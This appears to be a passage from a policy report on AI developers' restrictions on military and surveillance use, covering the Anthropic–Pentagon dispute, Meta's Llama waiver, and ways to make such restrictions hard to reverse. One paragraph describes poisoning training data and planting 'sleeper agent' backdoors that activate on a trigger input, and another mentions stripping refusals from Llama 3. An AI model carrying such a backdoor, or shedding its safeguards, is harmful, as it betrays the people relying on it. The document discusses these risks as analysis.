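The argument that a rival army would ignore strict rules doesn't apply to hosted models either, because the provider can refuse one side and serve the other. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore can't use this argument to justify looser rules.

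### Do democracies need these models for defence?

Clegg, Google and Amodei all argue that companies in democratic countries should help their own governments, because democracies should be able to defend themselves, AI will matter a great deal to defence, and rivals are developing it quickly. People who support defending democracies can still disagree, because it is unclear how much commercial models strengthen an army.

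They might even weaken it, according to *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024). An enemy could plant false material on web pages that developers later collect for training, or hide a "sleeper agent" in a model so that it behaves normally until a particular input sets it off. An enemy could also question a model to extract personal data from its training material. The researchers think open-weight and hosted models are both exposed, and conclude that it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems altogether. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said such models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

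Their evidence comes mostly from experiments that demonstrate the attacks, and they describe no case of an enemy using one against an army. The danger also depends on what the model is used for, since a poisoned model that misreads a spare-parts order does less damage than one that misreads a radar report.

Ten days after Google dropped its pledge on weapons, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. Google had cited global competition as a reason for changing its principles. Hassabis's warning means that joining the race adds a safety risk that Google's announcement left out, though a company can regret a race and still want its own side to win.

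Clegg's examples of defence work suggest a more modest argument. Most of them involved no fighting, and if most military work is like that, a ban on all of it forbids far more than necessary. The premise is very probably true, although Clegg gave no figures. But the argument only justifies allowing the harmless work. AI2's licence already allowed an army to run its payroll while forbidding weapons work, so Meta could have done the same.

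Office work is also hard to separate from combat. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) says that the US military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in its war on Iran. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. A model that summarises reports for an analyst can also produce a target list without being changed. This is a reason to define permitted work by how the output is used, although that is harder for a company to check than the customer's job title.

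### Should a vendor or a government decide?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, thinks the companies should never have set limits. In his view, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how a democracy uses force. A vendor that forbids something the law allows takes part of that decision for itself, so he thinks vendors should accept all lawful uses. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he objected to any company making policy "above and beyond what Congress has passed".

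In an interview transcribed by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, Michael compares an AI model to an aircraft, since Boeing doesn't tell the air force where it may fly its planes. Salamander, a military blogger, recalled planning operations in Kabul around the rules that each country set for its own troops. In his example, a district might have 2,500 allied soldiers, of whom only 100 were allowed to fight. A commander who relied on several AI models, each with its own list of forbidden tasks, could have a similar problem.

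The aircraft comparison leaves out that the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions and may choose a contractor that suits it better. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that suppliers often restrict where a technology may be used or who may use it. If Boeing sold a plane on condition that nobody flew it over the Arctic, the air force could buy a different plane. A company that declines to sell on other terms isn't governing anyone, though it comes closer when no other supplier has a comparable product.

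Michael's appeal to Congress has another weakness. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, notes that Congress has required some reporting on military AI but has set no substantive rules on which uses are acceptable. The restrictions on autonomous weapons that Michael cites are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change. An all-lawful-uses term therefore often leaves the defence secretary, rather than Congress, to decide which uses are acceptable.

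In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a company and a government disagree about what the law means. The Pentagon's answer was largely that the company should trust it. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but refused to write down a promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance or for final targeting decisions without a human. "You have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. Anthropic replied that the proposed wording would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will".

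Amodei claims a kind of authority of his own. According to Pirate Wires, he told CBS that the law had not caught up with AI, and that for now the developers were the ones who "see this technology on the front line". Developers know more than legislators about how their models fail, so they are well placed to advise on reliability. But that knowledge gives them no special standing to decide how much privacy citizens should have.

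Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests testing any principle by applying it to a government one likes better. Suppose a future president wants to use xAI's model to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights law, and xAI refuses. People who cheered Anthropic's refusal would probably want that president to be free to drop xAI. Rozenshtein concludes that companies should be free to refuse and governments should be free to switch suppliers, but neither should be able to force the other to cooperate. He thinks Congress should write the rules.

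Some human rights groups reject both sides' claims to set the limits. Michael De Dora of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said in a statement published by the Abolitionist Law Center (2026) that neither Anthropic nor the department "gets to define for themselves" the lawful use of AI in targeting. He is right about the law, because international law binds both. But someone still has to write the contract before any court considers the question, and in early 2026 that fell to Amodei for Anthropic and Emil Michael for the department.

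### Are the models reliable enough?

The main safety argument against military use is that language models make confident mistakes, mistakes in targeting kill people, and officers working at speed will not catch enough of them. Amodei applies this argument only to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Khlaaf and colleagues also apply it to intelligence and target selection, as do Shoker and Dorsey.

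Khlaaf and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary commercial models often escalated the fighting in simulated conflicts. They also point to Lavender and two other Israeli systems that used personal data to help choose targets in Gaza, with many civilian deaths. They acknowledge that these systems were not language models. The use of these systems in Gaza shows what can happen when an army acts on error-prone predictions, but it isn't evidence of how often Claude or Llama would be wrong. The models tested in the simulations are now well over two years old, and today's are far more capable.

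Better evidence might come from Iran, but the figures, though alarming, don't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the number of bombs dropped. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets there in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. AI tools helped generate and prioritise the targets. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days.

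Defenders of AI targeting reply that people make mistakes too, and that better intelligence allows more precise strikes. The Pentagon reported that two AI tools cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that a faster check isn't necessarily more accurate.

A fair test would compare strikes planned with and without the models, under the same time pressure. Shoker and Dorsey write that AI companies' safety tests don't cover this kind of work, so the models' reliability at it is a factual question without a good answer yet. The disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime is about values. Shoker and Dorsey want governments to show that a system works before they use it, while Hegseth has called safety and legal practices "operational risks".

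The reliability argument may also weaken as models improve. Amodei says that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. Better models would worsen another of his worries. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button". A leader who needs thousands of soldiers to fire on a crowd runs the risk that some will refuse, and obedient drones would remove that risk.

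### Does the law already forbid mass surveillance?

Amodei's case for a contractual ban on mass surveillance depends partly on his claim that American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. If he is right, a contract that allows all lawful uses would let an agency use AI to combine those records.

The factual claim is correct. Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that a 1986 law bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies, but doesn't cover data brokers, which barely existed at the time. A company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can sell it to the government.

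Agencies use this gap. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter* that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location records. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department that was negotiating with Anthropic, does not think the ruling requires a warrant for data it can buy. The FBI's director had also recently confirmed that the bureau was buying Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026).

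Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Common Dreams). Parnell and Amodei could both be sincere if the Pentagon doesn't count analysing purchased records as surveillance. In that case, a contract that only acknowledged existing law would not restrict the practice.

A better reply for the Pentagon is that legislators should close the gap for every agency and every supplier. Some legislators are trying to do this. The American Prospect (2026) reports that in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 25 to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A committee vote is only an early step, but this one would have been pointless if the law already forbade the purchases.

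How much of this analysis a government should do is a question of values. Rozenshtein thinks AI analysis of publicly available information might be what intelligence agencies need to find real threats. Anthropic's limit protects only Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Dorsey and colleagues observe that the limit presumably allows mass surveillance of everyone else, which is hard to defend if the objection is to surveillance harming the people watched. The limit makes more sense if the worry is about a government controlling its own voters.

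### Can a company rely on its allies to obey the law?

Meta decided country by country which armies could use Llama. Clegg left it to those countries to use the model lawfully, and pointed to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that the United States and many of its allies have endorsed. The arrangement is reasonable only if friendly democracies can generally be relied on to obey the laws of war.

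Critics say the United States itself has given reason for doubt. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights & Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), filed in Anthropic's lawsuit, argues that the Pentagon has already used Anthropic's technology to violate international law. This is an allegation by campaigners, not a court's finding. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that it is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The inference is weak, because the Pentagon could reject a vendor's terms on principle and still apply strict rules of its own.

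The Pentagon's cuts to its own safeguards are stronger evidence. Shoker and Dorsey report that its centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, and Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers. These changes remove people whose job was to prevent unlawful strikes, though they don't prove that any particular strike was unlawful.

Clegg's side can answer that democracies at least find out about their failures. The staffing figures come from an annual report that Congress requires from the Pentagon, and a newspaper exposed the Israeli surveillance project that ran on Microsoft's cloud. An authoritarian government would be unlikely to allow either. That is a good reason to prefer supplying democracies, but exposure usually comes after the harm, so a company that selects customers by nationality still needs rules about how they use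 its models.

### Did Meta let down its users?

Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, argues that Meta's exception created a moral dilemma for ordinary people. Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, reasons that the public helps to improve Llama by using it and that armies now use it too, so someone who asks for a caption on Instagram may be unknowingly contributing to a military programme.

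Whether this happens depends on how Meta collects training data. The argument fails for downloaded copies of Llama, because using one doesn't change the weights or send anything back to Meta. It is more plausible for Meta's own apps, where the company could train a later model on what people type. Assaad found it unclear whether users could opt out.

The moral premise of this complaint is that people who help build something under one set of rules deserve a say, or at least a warning, before the rules change. Meta could reply that it never promised to keep the ban and that its exception took no rights from anyone else. That reply is legally sound, but it would not satisfy a developer who chose Llama because of the ban and spent months improving it. The complaint would be even stronger if volunteers had built the model together.

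Some contributors might tamper with the software in protest. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, people altered open-source programs to display anti-war messages or delete files on Russian and Belarusian computers. Assaad expects military use to make open-source AI more vulnerable to this kind of tampering. Llama is less exposed than most open-source software because Meta controls the official weights.

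### Does any limit on purpose betray open source?

Stallman thinks a ban on military use would be wrong even if every army obeyed it, because he believes users should control their software. He compares a restricted program to a pen sold with conditions on what the buyer may write. He is not a pacifist, and has supported efforts to persuade armies to switch to free software so that they can check it for back doors.

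He also predicts that restrictions would multiply. One developer would ban meat processing and another would ban drawings of Mohammad, until anyone using a system built from hundreds of programs had to check hundreds of licences before starting work. This prediction fits an operating system better than an AI model, because a model is usually built on only a few earlier ones. Licences do still pile up when one developer builds on another's work.

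The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, gives a different reason. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that nobody can know in advance what good or harm a program will do, and notes that Linux now runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. The organisation dislikes even a rule that users must obey the law, because the law may be unjust. The Free Software Foundation went further in April 2026, calling RAILs "nonfree and unethical", according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It complained that a RAIL restricts users while letting the developer withhold the training data and source code.

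The software developer who blogs as mjg59 (2019) made the opposing case before most of these AI licences existed, arguing that a free software licence can stop your neighbour from denying others the freedom to share the code, but not from using the code to deny them other fundamental freedoms. The Ethical Source movement, founded by Coraline Ada Ehmke, who created the Hippocratic License, wants developers to be able to forbid harmful uses, as The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* describes. No experiment could settle this dispute, because it is about whether the user's freedom should give way to other people's safety.

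Meta can't use the open-source objection to defend its waiver for Llama, because the waiver kept the ban for everyone outside a chosen group, and the open-source definition forbids discrimination between people as well as between purposes. The objection does support the Apache licence for Muse Glimmer. It has little bearing on Claude or ChatGPT, since the users of a hosted model never control the software.

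By Stallman's reasoning, developers may act on their conscience only by deciding what a program can do. He would let a developer that objects to air strikes decline to build a targeting tool, but not forbid others to build one from its code.

### Are narrow limits better than a total ban?

Amodei rejects both a total ban on military use and the demand that companies allow all lawful uses. He supports partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, as well as operational planning and cyber operations. He assumes that a few uses are far more dangerous than the rest and that a company can describe them in advance, so it can allow the military all other uses. He told CBS News that Anthropic had no evidence that the military had ever run into either of its two "narrow exceptions".

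Michael says this approach did not work in practice. In podcast remarks reported by SecurityWeek, he said that when he described an emergency, such as an attack by a swarm of drones, Anthropic would offer an exception for it, but he could not predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years. This is a strong objection to the 25 pages of restrictions he says he found in the original contract. It is a weaker objection to two limits, because the military doesn't have to foresee its needs if everything outside those limits is allowed.

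One of his examples does raise a problem for the limit on autonomous weapons. In an account published in The Republic, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator can't pick out the target by eye. Michael considers an automatic response low-risk because it would happen in space. He has a point, but it is a reason to word the limit more carefully, perhaps so that it covers only attacks on people. The missile shield also might not need Claude, because the Pentagon has used machine vision in targeting since 2021.

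Other critics think the two limits forbid too little. Shoker and Dorsey call them a "remarkably low bar" that draws attention away from the tools armies already use to choose targets. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that having a human authorise an attack is not a sufficient safeguard. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to check each target a system proposed. Such a system would satisfy a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because a person approves every strike.

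A limit can be narrow without being that weak. A company could forbid the use of its model to select people as targets and still allow translation, logistics and missile defence. By this standard, OpenAI's change in January 2024, which kept a ban on weapons, is easier to defend than Google's a year later, which dropped the old pledges without adding narrower ones.

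## What would make a use restriction hard to reverse?

A use restriction is hard to reverse if the developer would lose something by dropping it and someone else can impose that loss. Few of the bans on military or surveillance use met both conditions. Meta, OpenAI and Google each loosened their limits without needing anyone else's consent. Economists have studied the same problem of promises that are easy to break in house sales and royal debts, and their work suggests several ways to make a ban last. Each has drawbacks, and a ban can also last too long.

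### What makes a promise credible

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he announces that he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. He can change this by first making an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller should believe him.

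A promise depends on giving up some freedom to break it. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation because, as Schelling points out, a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Others would have little reason to trust its promises. An AI developer that bans military use is in roughly that position, since nobody can sue it for lifting the ban, although it can sue a user who breaks it.

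A developer can still pledge its reputation, but this works only if people can see both the promise and whether the developer kept it. A private waiver therefore puts little of the developer's reputation at risk. Vague wording also weakens the pledge, because it is easier to reinterpret. Schelling advises negotiators who have to back down to find an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of the original commitment. When OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare", it described the update in its changelog as making the policies clearer.

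A precise ban leaves less room for excuses, especially if it covers something outsiders can observe, such as whether a company has sold to an army. But a ban on all military customers, like Edge Impulse's, also forbids a lot of harmless work.

North and Weingast (1989) studied the promises of kings in *Constitutions and Commitment*. They argue that the same rule has different effects when a ruler can easily revise it than when he can't. A ruler can earn trust by behaving well for years, or he can accept constraints that stop him from behaving badly. They found that good behaviour alone very seldom succeeded, because sooner or later a ruler needed money badly enough to break his word.

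A large defence contract could make an AI developer more willing to drop a use restriction, because the developer would then depend less on the customers and employees who valued it. Medieval kings defaulted on their debts in similar circumstances. They mostly repaid, since they wanted to borrow again, but the major defaults tended to come when a richer source of funds appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

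After the revolution of 1688, England had a stronger constraint, because the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements. Parliament represented wealthy people, who stood to lose if the king defaulted. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government. England was at war for most of that time and needed the money, but need alone doesn't explain why people were willing to lend. Earlier kings who needed money had resorted to forcing their subjects to lend it.

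### A ban before and after a defence contract

These ideas lead to a simple condition. A developer keeps a ban as long as

gain from dropping the ban < reputational cost + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the amount the developer would have to pay, multiplied by the chance that someone makes it pay.

A hypothetical company bans military use of its model. If it dropped the ban, losing customers and staff would cost it $8 million a year for five years, or $40 million in total. At first, only a few small military customers are interested, and they would bring in $10 million in profit. Then a defence ministry offers a contract that raises the possible profit to $90 million.

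| Situation | Gain | Reputational cost | Expected penalty | Keeps the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | $10m | $40m | None | Yes |
| After the contract | $90m | $40m | None | No |
| After the contract, with a 60% chance of paying $100m | $90m | $40m | $60m | Yes |
| After the contract, with a 40% chance of paying $100m | $90m | $40m | $40m | No |

The company's attitude to war is the same in every row. The ban looked firm before the contract only because nobody had offered the company enough money to test it. The sum at stake is the same in the last two rows, which shows why doubts about whether a court would enforce a penalty matter so much.

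Secrecy also changes the result. If the company grants a private waiver with only a one in five chance of being found out, the expected reputational cost falls from $40 million to $8 million, and even the small customers are worth more than the ban. A company close to bankruptcy may reason the same way, because it cares about this year's $8 million and not about losses in years it may never see. North and Weingast describe kings at war who discounted the future for this reason.

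It also matters who would receive the penalty. Suppose the $100 million would go to a single charity, which gets nothing while the ban stays in place. The company could offer the charity $20 million to give up its claim. The charity would gain by accepting, and the company could lift the ban and still come out $30 million ahead. Schelling noticed this flaw in his own example, where the seller of the house could pay the third person to cancel the bet. He suggested that bets with many people would be harder to undo, because it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. Another solution is to give the claim to someone who wants the ban more than the money.

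A company may also keep a restriction because its leaders believe in it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its last two limits, even though giving in would have helped it avoid losses that it put at several billion dollars. It may have expected to win in court or to gain other customers' respect, but its leaders also seem to have cared about the limits themselves. Outsiders can't measure such commitment in advance, and it may not survive a change of leadership.

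### Four tests of a restriction

To judge how durable a restriction is, one can ask who can change it, whose objections would have legal force, whether a change must be public and what the developer would lose by making it. The table applies these tests to the main ways developers have loosened their terms.

| | Who can change the term? | Who can object? | Must the change be public? | What does it cost the developer? |
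|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The developer | Nobody | No | Very little if it stays private |
| Rewritten policy | The developer | Usually nobody | The new text is public, but the developer need not announce it | Bad publicity if someone compares the versions |
| Relicensed successor | The model's owner | Nobody | Yes, because the licence comes with the weights | Little, and it may attract users |
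| Negotiated contract | The developer and the customer together | Either of them | Usually not | Whatever the contract provides |

A negotiated contract seems hardest to reverse, since it is the only option that needs a second party's consent to change. But when the customer is an army, the second party usually wants fewer limits. The Pentagon would gladly have agreed to remove Anthropic's restrictions. Parliament's consent protected lenders because Parliament represented people whom a default would hurt. Likewise, a veto over lifting a military ban is useful only if its holder would be worse off without the ban.

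Copies of an older open-weight model keep their original terms after the developer changes its licence, but this offers little protection if an army can download a better successor under looser terms.

Policymakers have sometimes relied on terms that would fail all four tests. In early 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked whether open models might worsen inequality in fields such as health care and criminal justice. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta mentioned in its answer that its Llama 2 policy prohibited "specific high risk use cases". Eight months later, Meta announced its exception to the military ban in the same family of policies. It did not need the agency's permission.

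### Copyright spread among many contributors

If many people own parts of a work, none of them can change its licence alone. Linux, the operating system kernel, has stayed under version 2 of the GPL for decades. Thousands of programmers hold copyright in parts of it, and anyone who wanted to move the whole program to another licence would have to get their agreement or replace their code.

Determined developers can overcome the difficulty. The volunteers behind the VLC media player tracked down contributors in 2011 and 2012 and moved most of the program to a looser licence. Many companies avoid the problem by having contributors sign an agreement that lets the company relicense their work.

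Dividing copyright among contributors would also work badly for AI models. Nobody can identify which weights came from a contributor's suggestions, the way a programmer can identify the lines of code she wrote. If copyright doesn't protect weights, as Henderson and Lemley think likely, there is nothing to divide. A group of developers could sign a contract requiring unanimous consent for any change, but it would bind only those who signed. Most large companies train their models without outside partners who could ask for such a contract.

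### A right for outsiders to sue

A licence could give people outside the agreement a right to enforce it. American courts are still deciding whether buyers can enforce the GPL, which has no explicit clause granting that right. In 2018, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit organisation, bought a Vizio television that contained software under the GPL. It asked Vizio for the source code, found the answers inadequate and sued in 2021 as a customer rather than as an author of the software.

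The case shows how uncertain such a right is when the licence doesn't spell it out. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*, the judge at first leaned towards finding that Vizio had made a direct contract with the Conservancy, but tentatively rejected the argument that the Conservancy could sue as an outside beneficiary, mostly on procedural grounds. In February 2026 the judge sent both questions to trial. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, says the Conservancy must also prove that Vizio's breach harmed it. That may be difficult for an organisation that wants to promote open source rather than recover money. The court could instead order Vizio to hand over the code.

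A civilian in a war zone would face a harder task, since she would rarely know which model had been used to help choose a target. A human rights organisation might be better placed. Contractor and colleagues note that the rights owner or a "designee" enforces the licence, so a developer could appoint such an organisation as its designee.

However, most rights of this kind are against the user. If the developer grants an army a waiver, the army is no longer breaking the licence, and the outsider has nothing to sue over. To prevent that, the developer would have to make its own promise, such as not to permit anyone to use the model to select people as targets. The outsider could then sue the developer for granting the waiver. Company lawyers would probably advise against making that promise because it would expose the developer to such lawsuits.

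### Notice periods and public logs of exceptions

A developer could promise to announce any change some months before it takes effect and to publish a list of its exceptions. The US government already has a similar rule for its own exceptions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

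The annual defence law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of Congress about each waiver within 30 days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long it should last. An earlier law requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive itself.

AI companies disclose much less, and none of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI publishes a full list of its exceptions. A log in the Pentagon's format could list the type of customer, the clause waived and the date the exception ends. If the customer is secret, the log could at least include the exception in a total without identifying anyone.

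The Pentagon's notices also show how limited this remedy is. Congressional committees may receive them after a weapon is already in use, with a classified annex if necessary, and a committee that dislikes a waiver has to persuade the rest of Congress to act. Readers of a company's log would have even less power, though publicity can be enough when employees and customers care, as when Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after an outcry. Announcing a change three months in advance would give people time to protest before the company had signed anything, and would make the change more damaging to the company's reputation even if nobody had a right to stop it.

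### Control by a trust or charter

A company can give some control to people who don't profit from its sales. But a non-profit board controlled OpenAI when the company deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. OpenAI's 2018 charter also committed it to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity, but the charter did not mention armies, so the company could argue that helping a democracy's armed forces was consistent with it.

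In 2023, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, would choose some of its directors and eventually a majority. The trustees can influence the company's direction this way, but choosing directors doesn't give them the power to approve each change to a usage policy. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

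A more effective charter would contain the restriction itself and require the trustees' consent to change it. The trustees would have to be willing to defend the restriction, which would be hard to guarantee over many years. They might sincerely decide that their country needed the model. No charter would protect the company from government pressure either, such as the Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

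### Limits built into the model or service

Schelling observed that two countries agreeing not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy its usefulness, because neither can trust the other's promise. A developer could try something similar by releasing a model that is bad at military work. The developer then wouldn't need to trust the user, and couldn't lift the limit with a letter of permission.

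Nobody yet knows how to make a use restriction reliably hard to reverse in a model with open weights. Scale AI, for example, trained away many of Llama 3's refusals. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that there was no dependable way to stop people from modifying an open-weight model for harmful purposes, although researchers were working on ways to make this harder and more expensive. Henderson helped develop one of them, the "self-destructing" model, which is more expensive to retrain for a harmful task. A user with unlimited resources could still succeed, so the method might frustrate a small criminal group, but an army could have the budget to overcome it.

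Many military tasks are also too similar to civilian ones for built-in limits to separate them. A model that couldn't plan deliveries for an artillery unit couldn't plan them for a supermarket either. Such limits make more sense for narrow tasks with few peaceful uses.

The developer of a hosted model can build limits into the service and cut off anyone who breaks them, as Microsoft did to an Israeli intelligence unit. But these limits don't bind the developer, which can remove them at any time.

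Armies also have good reason to avoid a service that someone else can switch off. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a section of the annual US defence bill that reserves a role in the planned "Golden Dome" missile shield for federal employees and the armed forces. The section seems to be a response to companies that wanted to own the system and license its use to the Pentagon, which raised fears that a contractor could restrict it or shut it down. If lawmakers extend that approach to other AI systems, developers will have fewer chances to enforce limits by hosting their models themselves.

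### Statute

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are acceptable, rather than leave that to private terms. If the law forbids a use, the ban applies whichever model the user chooses, even if a developer changes its licence.

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others, but it does not make restrictions on military use harder to reverse, because it excludes systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private companies as well as public bodies, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, so the Act wouldn't stop a defence contractor from building a targeting system for a European army. The official reasons, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, are that the EU's treaties leave national security to its members and that public international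 law applies to defence.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system that an army shares with the police should fall under the Act when the police use it. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, notes that the EU's highest court has long read security exceptions strictly. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from IViR, a research institute in Amsterdam, adds that other laws may still apply and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice. These points mostly help limit surveillance at home and do little to limit the use of AI in war. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) raises the related problem of military technology moving into civilian use.

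EU members can fill the gap with national laws, but there is little sign that they have. In the United States, Congress has shown that it is willing to tell the Pentagon which models it may use. The defence law for 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek, based on where they come from. But Congress has mostly just asked for reports on what the Pentagon does with the models it uses.

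The defence law for 2027 may include stricter rules. A Senate committee had approved some by July 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both the Senate and House versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. In October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include robust limits. Committee approval doesn't make a rule law, and even if Congress enacts these rules, it could remove them later, because it passes a new defence law every year. Doing so would still require a public vote in both chambers, which is far more than any AI company needs to edit a policy.

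Legislators could also strengthen the licences themselves. California's AI Transparency Act already requires developers to attach certain terms to their models. The NTIA has suggested that a government agency could review and approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. If later changes also needed approval, the developer could not loosen the terms alone. But a government that wants the model for its own army could not be relied on to keep a military ban in place, unless the agency were independent of the officials who buy weapons.

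McDuff and colleagues accept that government regulation is the better tool in the long term, but laws take time to write, and they see licences as a way to fill the short-term gap. This is reasonable, although it means relying on the weaker protection while the technology is new. A national law also does not restrain a foreign army.

### The case for keeping terms changeable

Some bans should be reversed. If Meta had made its ban on using Llama to help manage power grids irreversible, the ban would have protected nobody from war and might have denied people a useful tool for years. The drafters of an AI licence can't foresee everything a model will do, and a wider ban is likely to contain more mistakes.

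The facts behind a ban may also change. McDuff and colleagues give the example of an error-prone translation program, which may be fine for a tourist but dangerous for medical or legal documents. If a later version is much more accurate, a ban based on those errors loses its purpose. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons could lose part of its justification in this way, but its limit on mass surveillance would not, since a more capable model would make surveillance more thorough.

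A ban that is hard to reverse could become dangerous if a new threat appeared. Suppose several democracies had persuaded their AI companies to ban military use permanently, and a neighbour then attacked one of them with large numbers of cheap drones. The defenders might need a model within weeks to help track the drones. If the ban could be lifted only with the consent of 1,000 contributors, or by a change in the law, they could be left without one. Schelling warned that a negotiator who commits himself too firmly may cause a stalemate that nobody wanted. Legislators run a similar risk. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress had some reason not to write detailed performance standards for military AI into law, because the standards might soon be out of date and hard to adjust.

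These are good arguments against permanent bans, but not against making a ban difficult to change. After 1688 the Crown could still alter its agreements if Parliament consented. A developer could likewise allow changes only after a public notice period and with the approval of an independent body. It could also allow emergency exceptions that expire after 90 days unless that body renews them. In the drone attack, the defenders would get their model immediately, and after 90 days the company would have to explain why they still needed it.

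How hard a use restriction should be to reverse depends on how the developer supplies the model. The provider of a hosted model can usually restore a limit it regrets dropping, so it can more safely try a short exception. If a developer that releases weights keeps a mistaken ban for six more months, armies lose six months of useful work, but if it lifts a good ban by mistake, the model stays available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to accept a slow procedure for lifting bans, even though they are free to change the licence on their next release.
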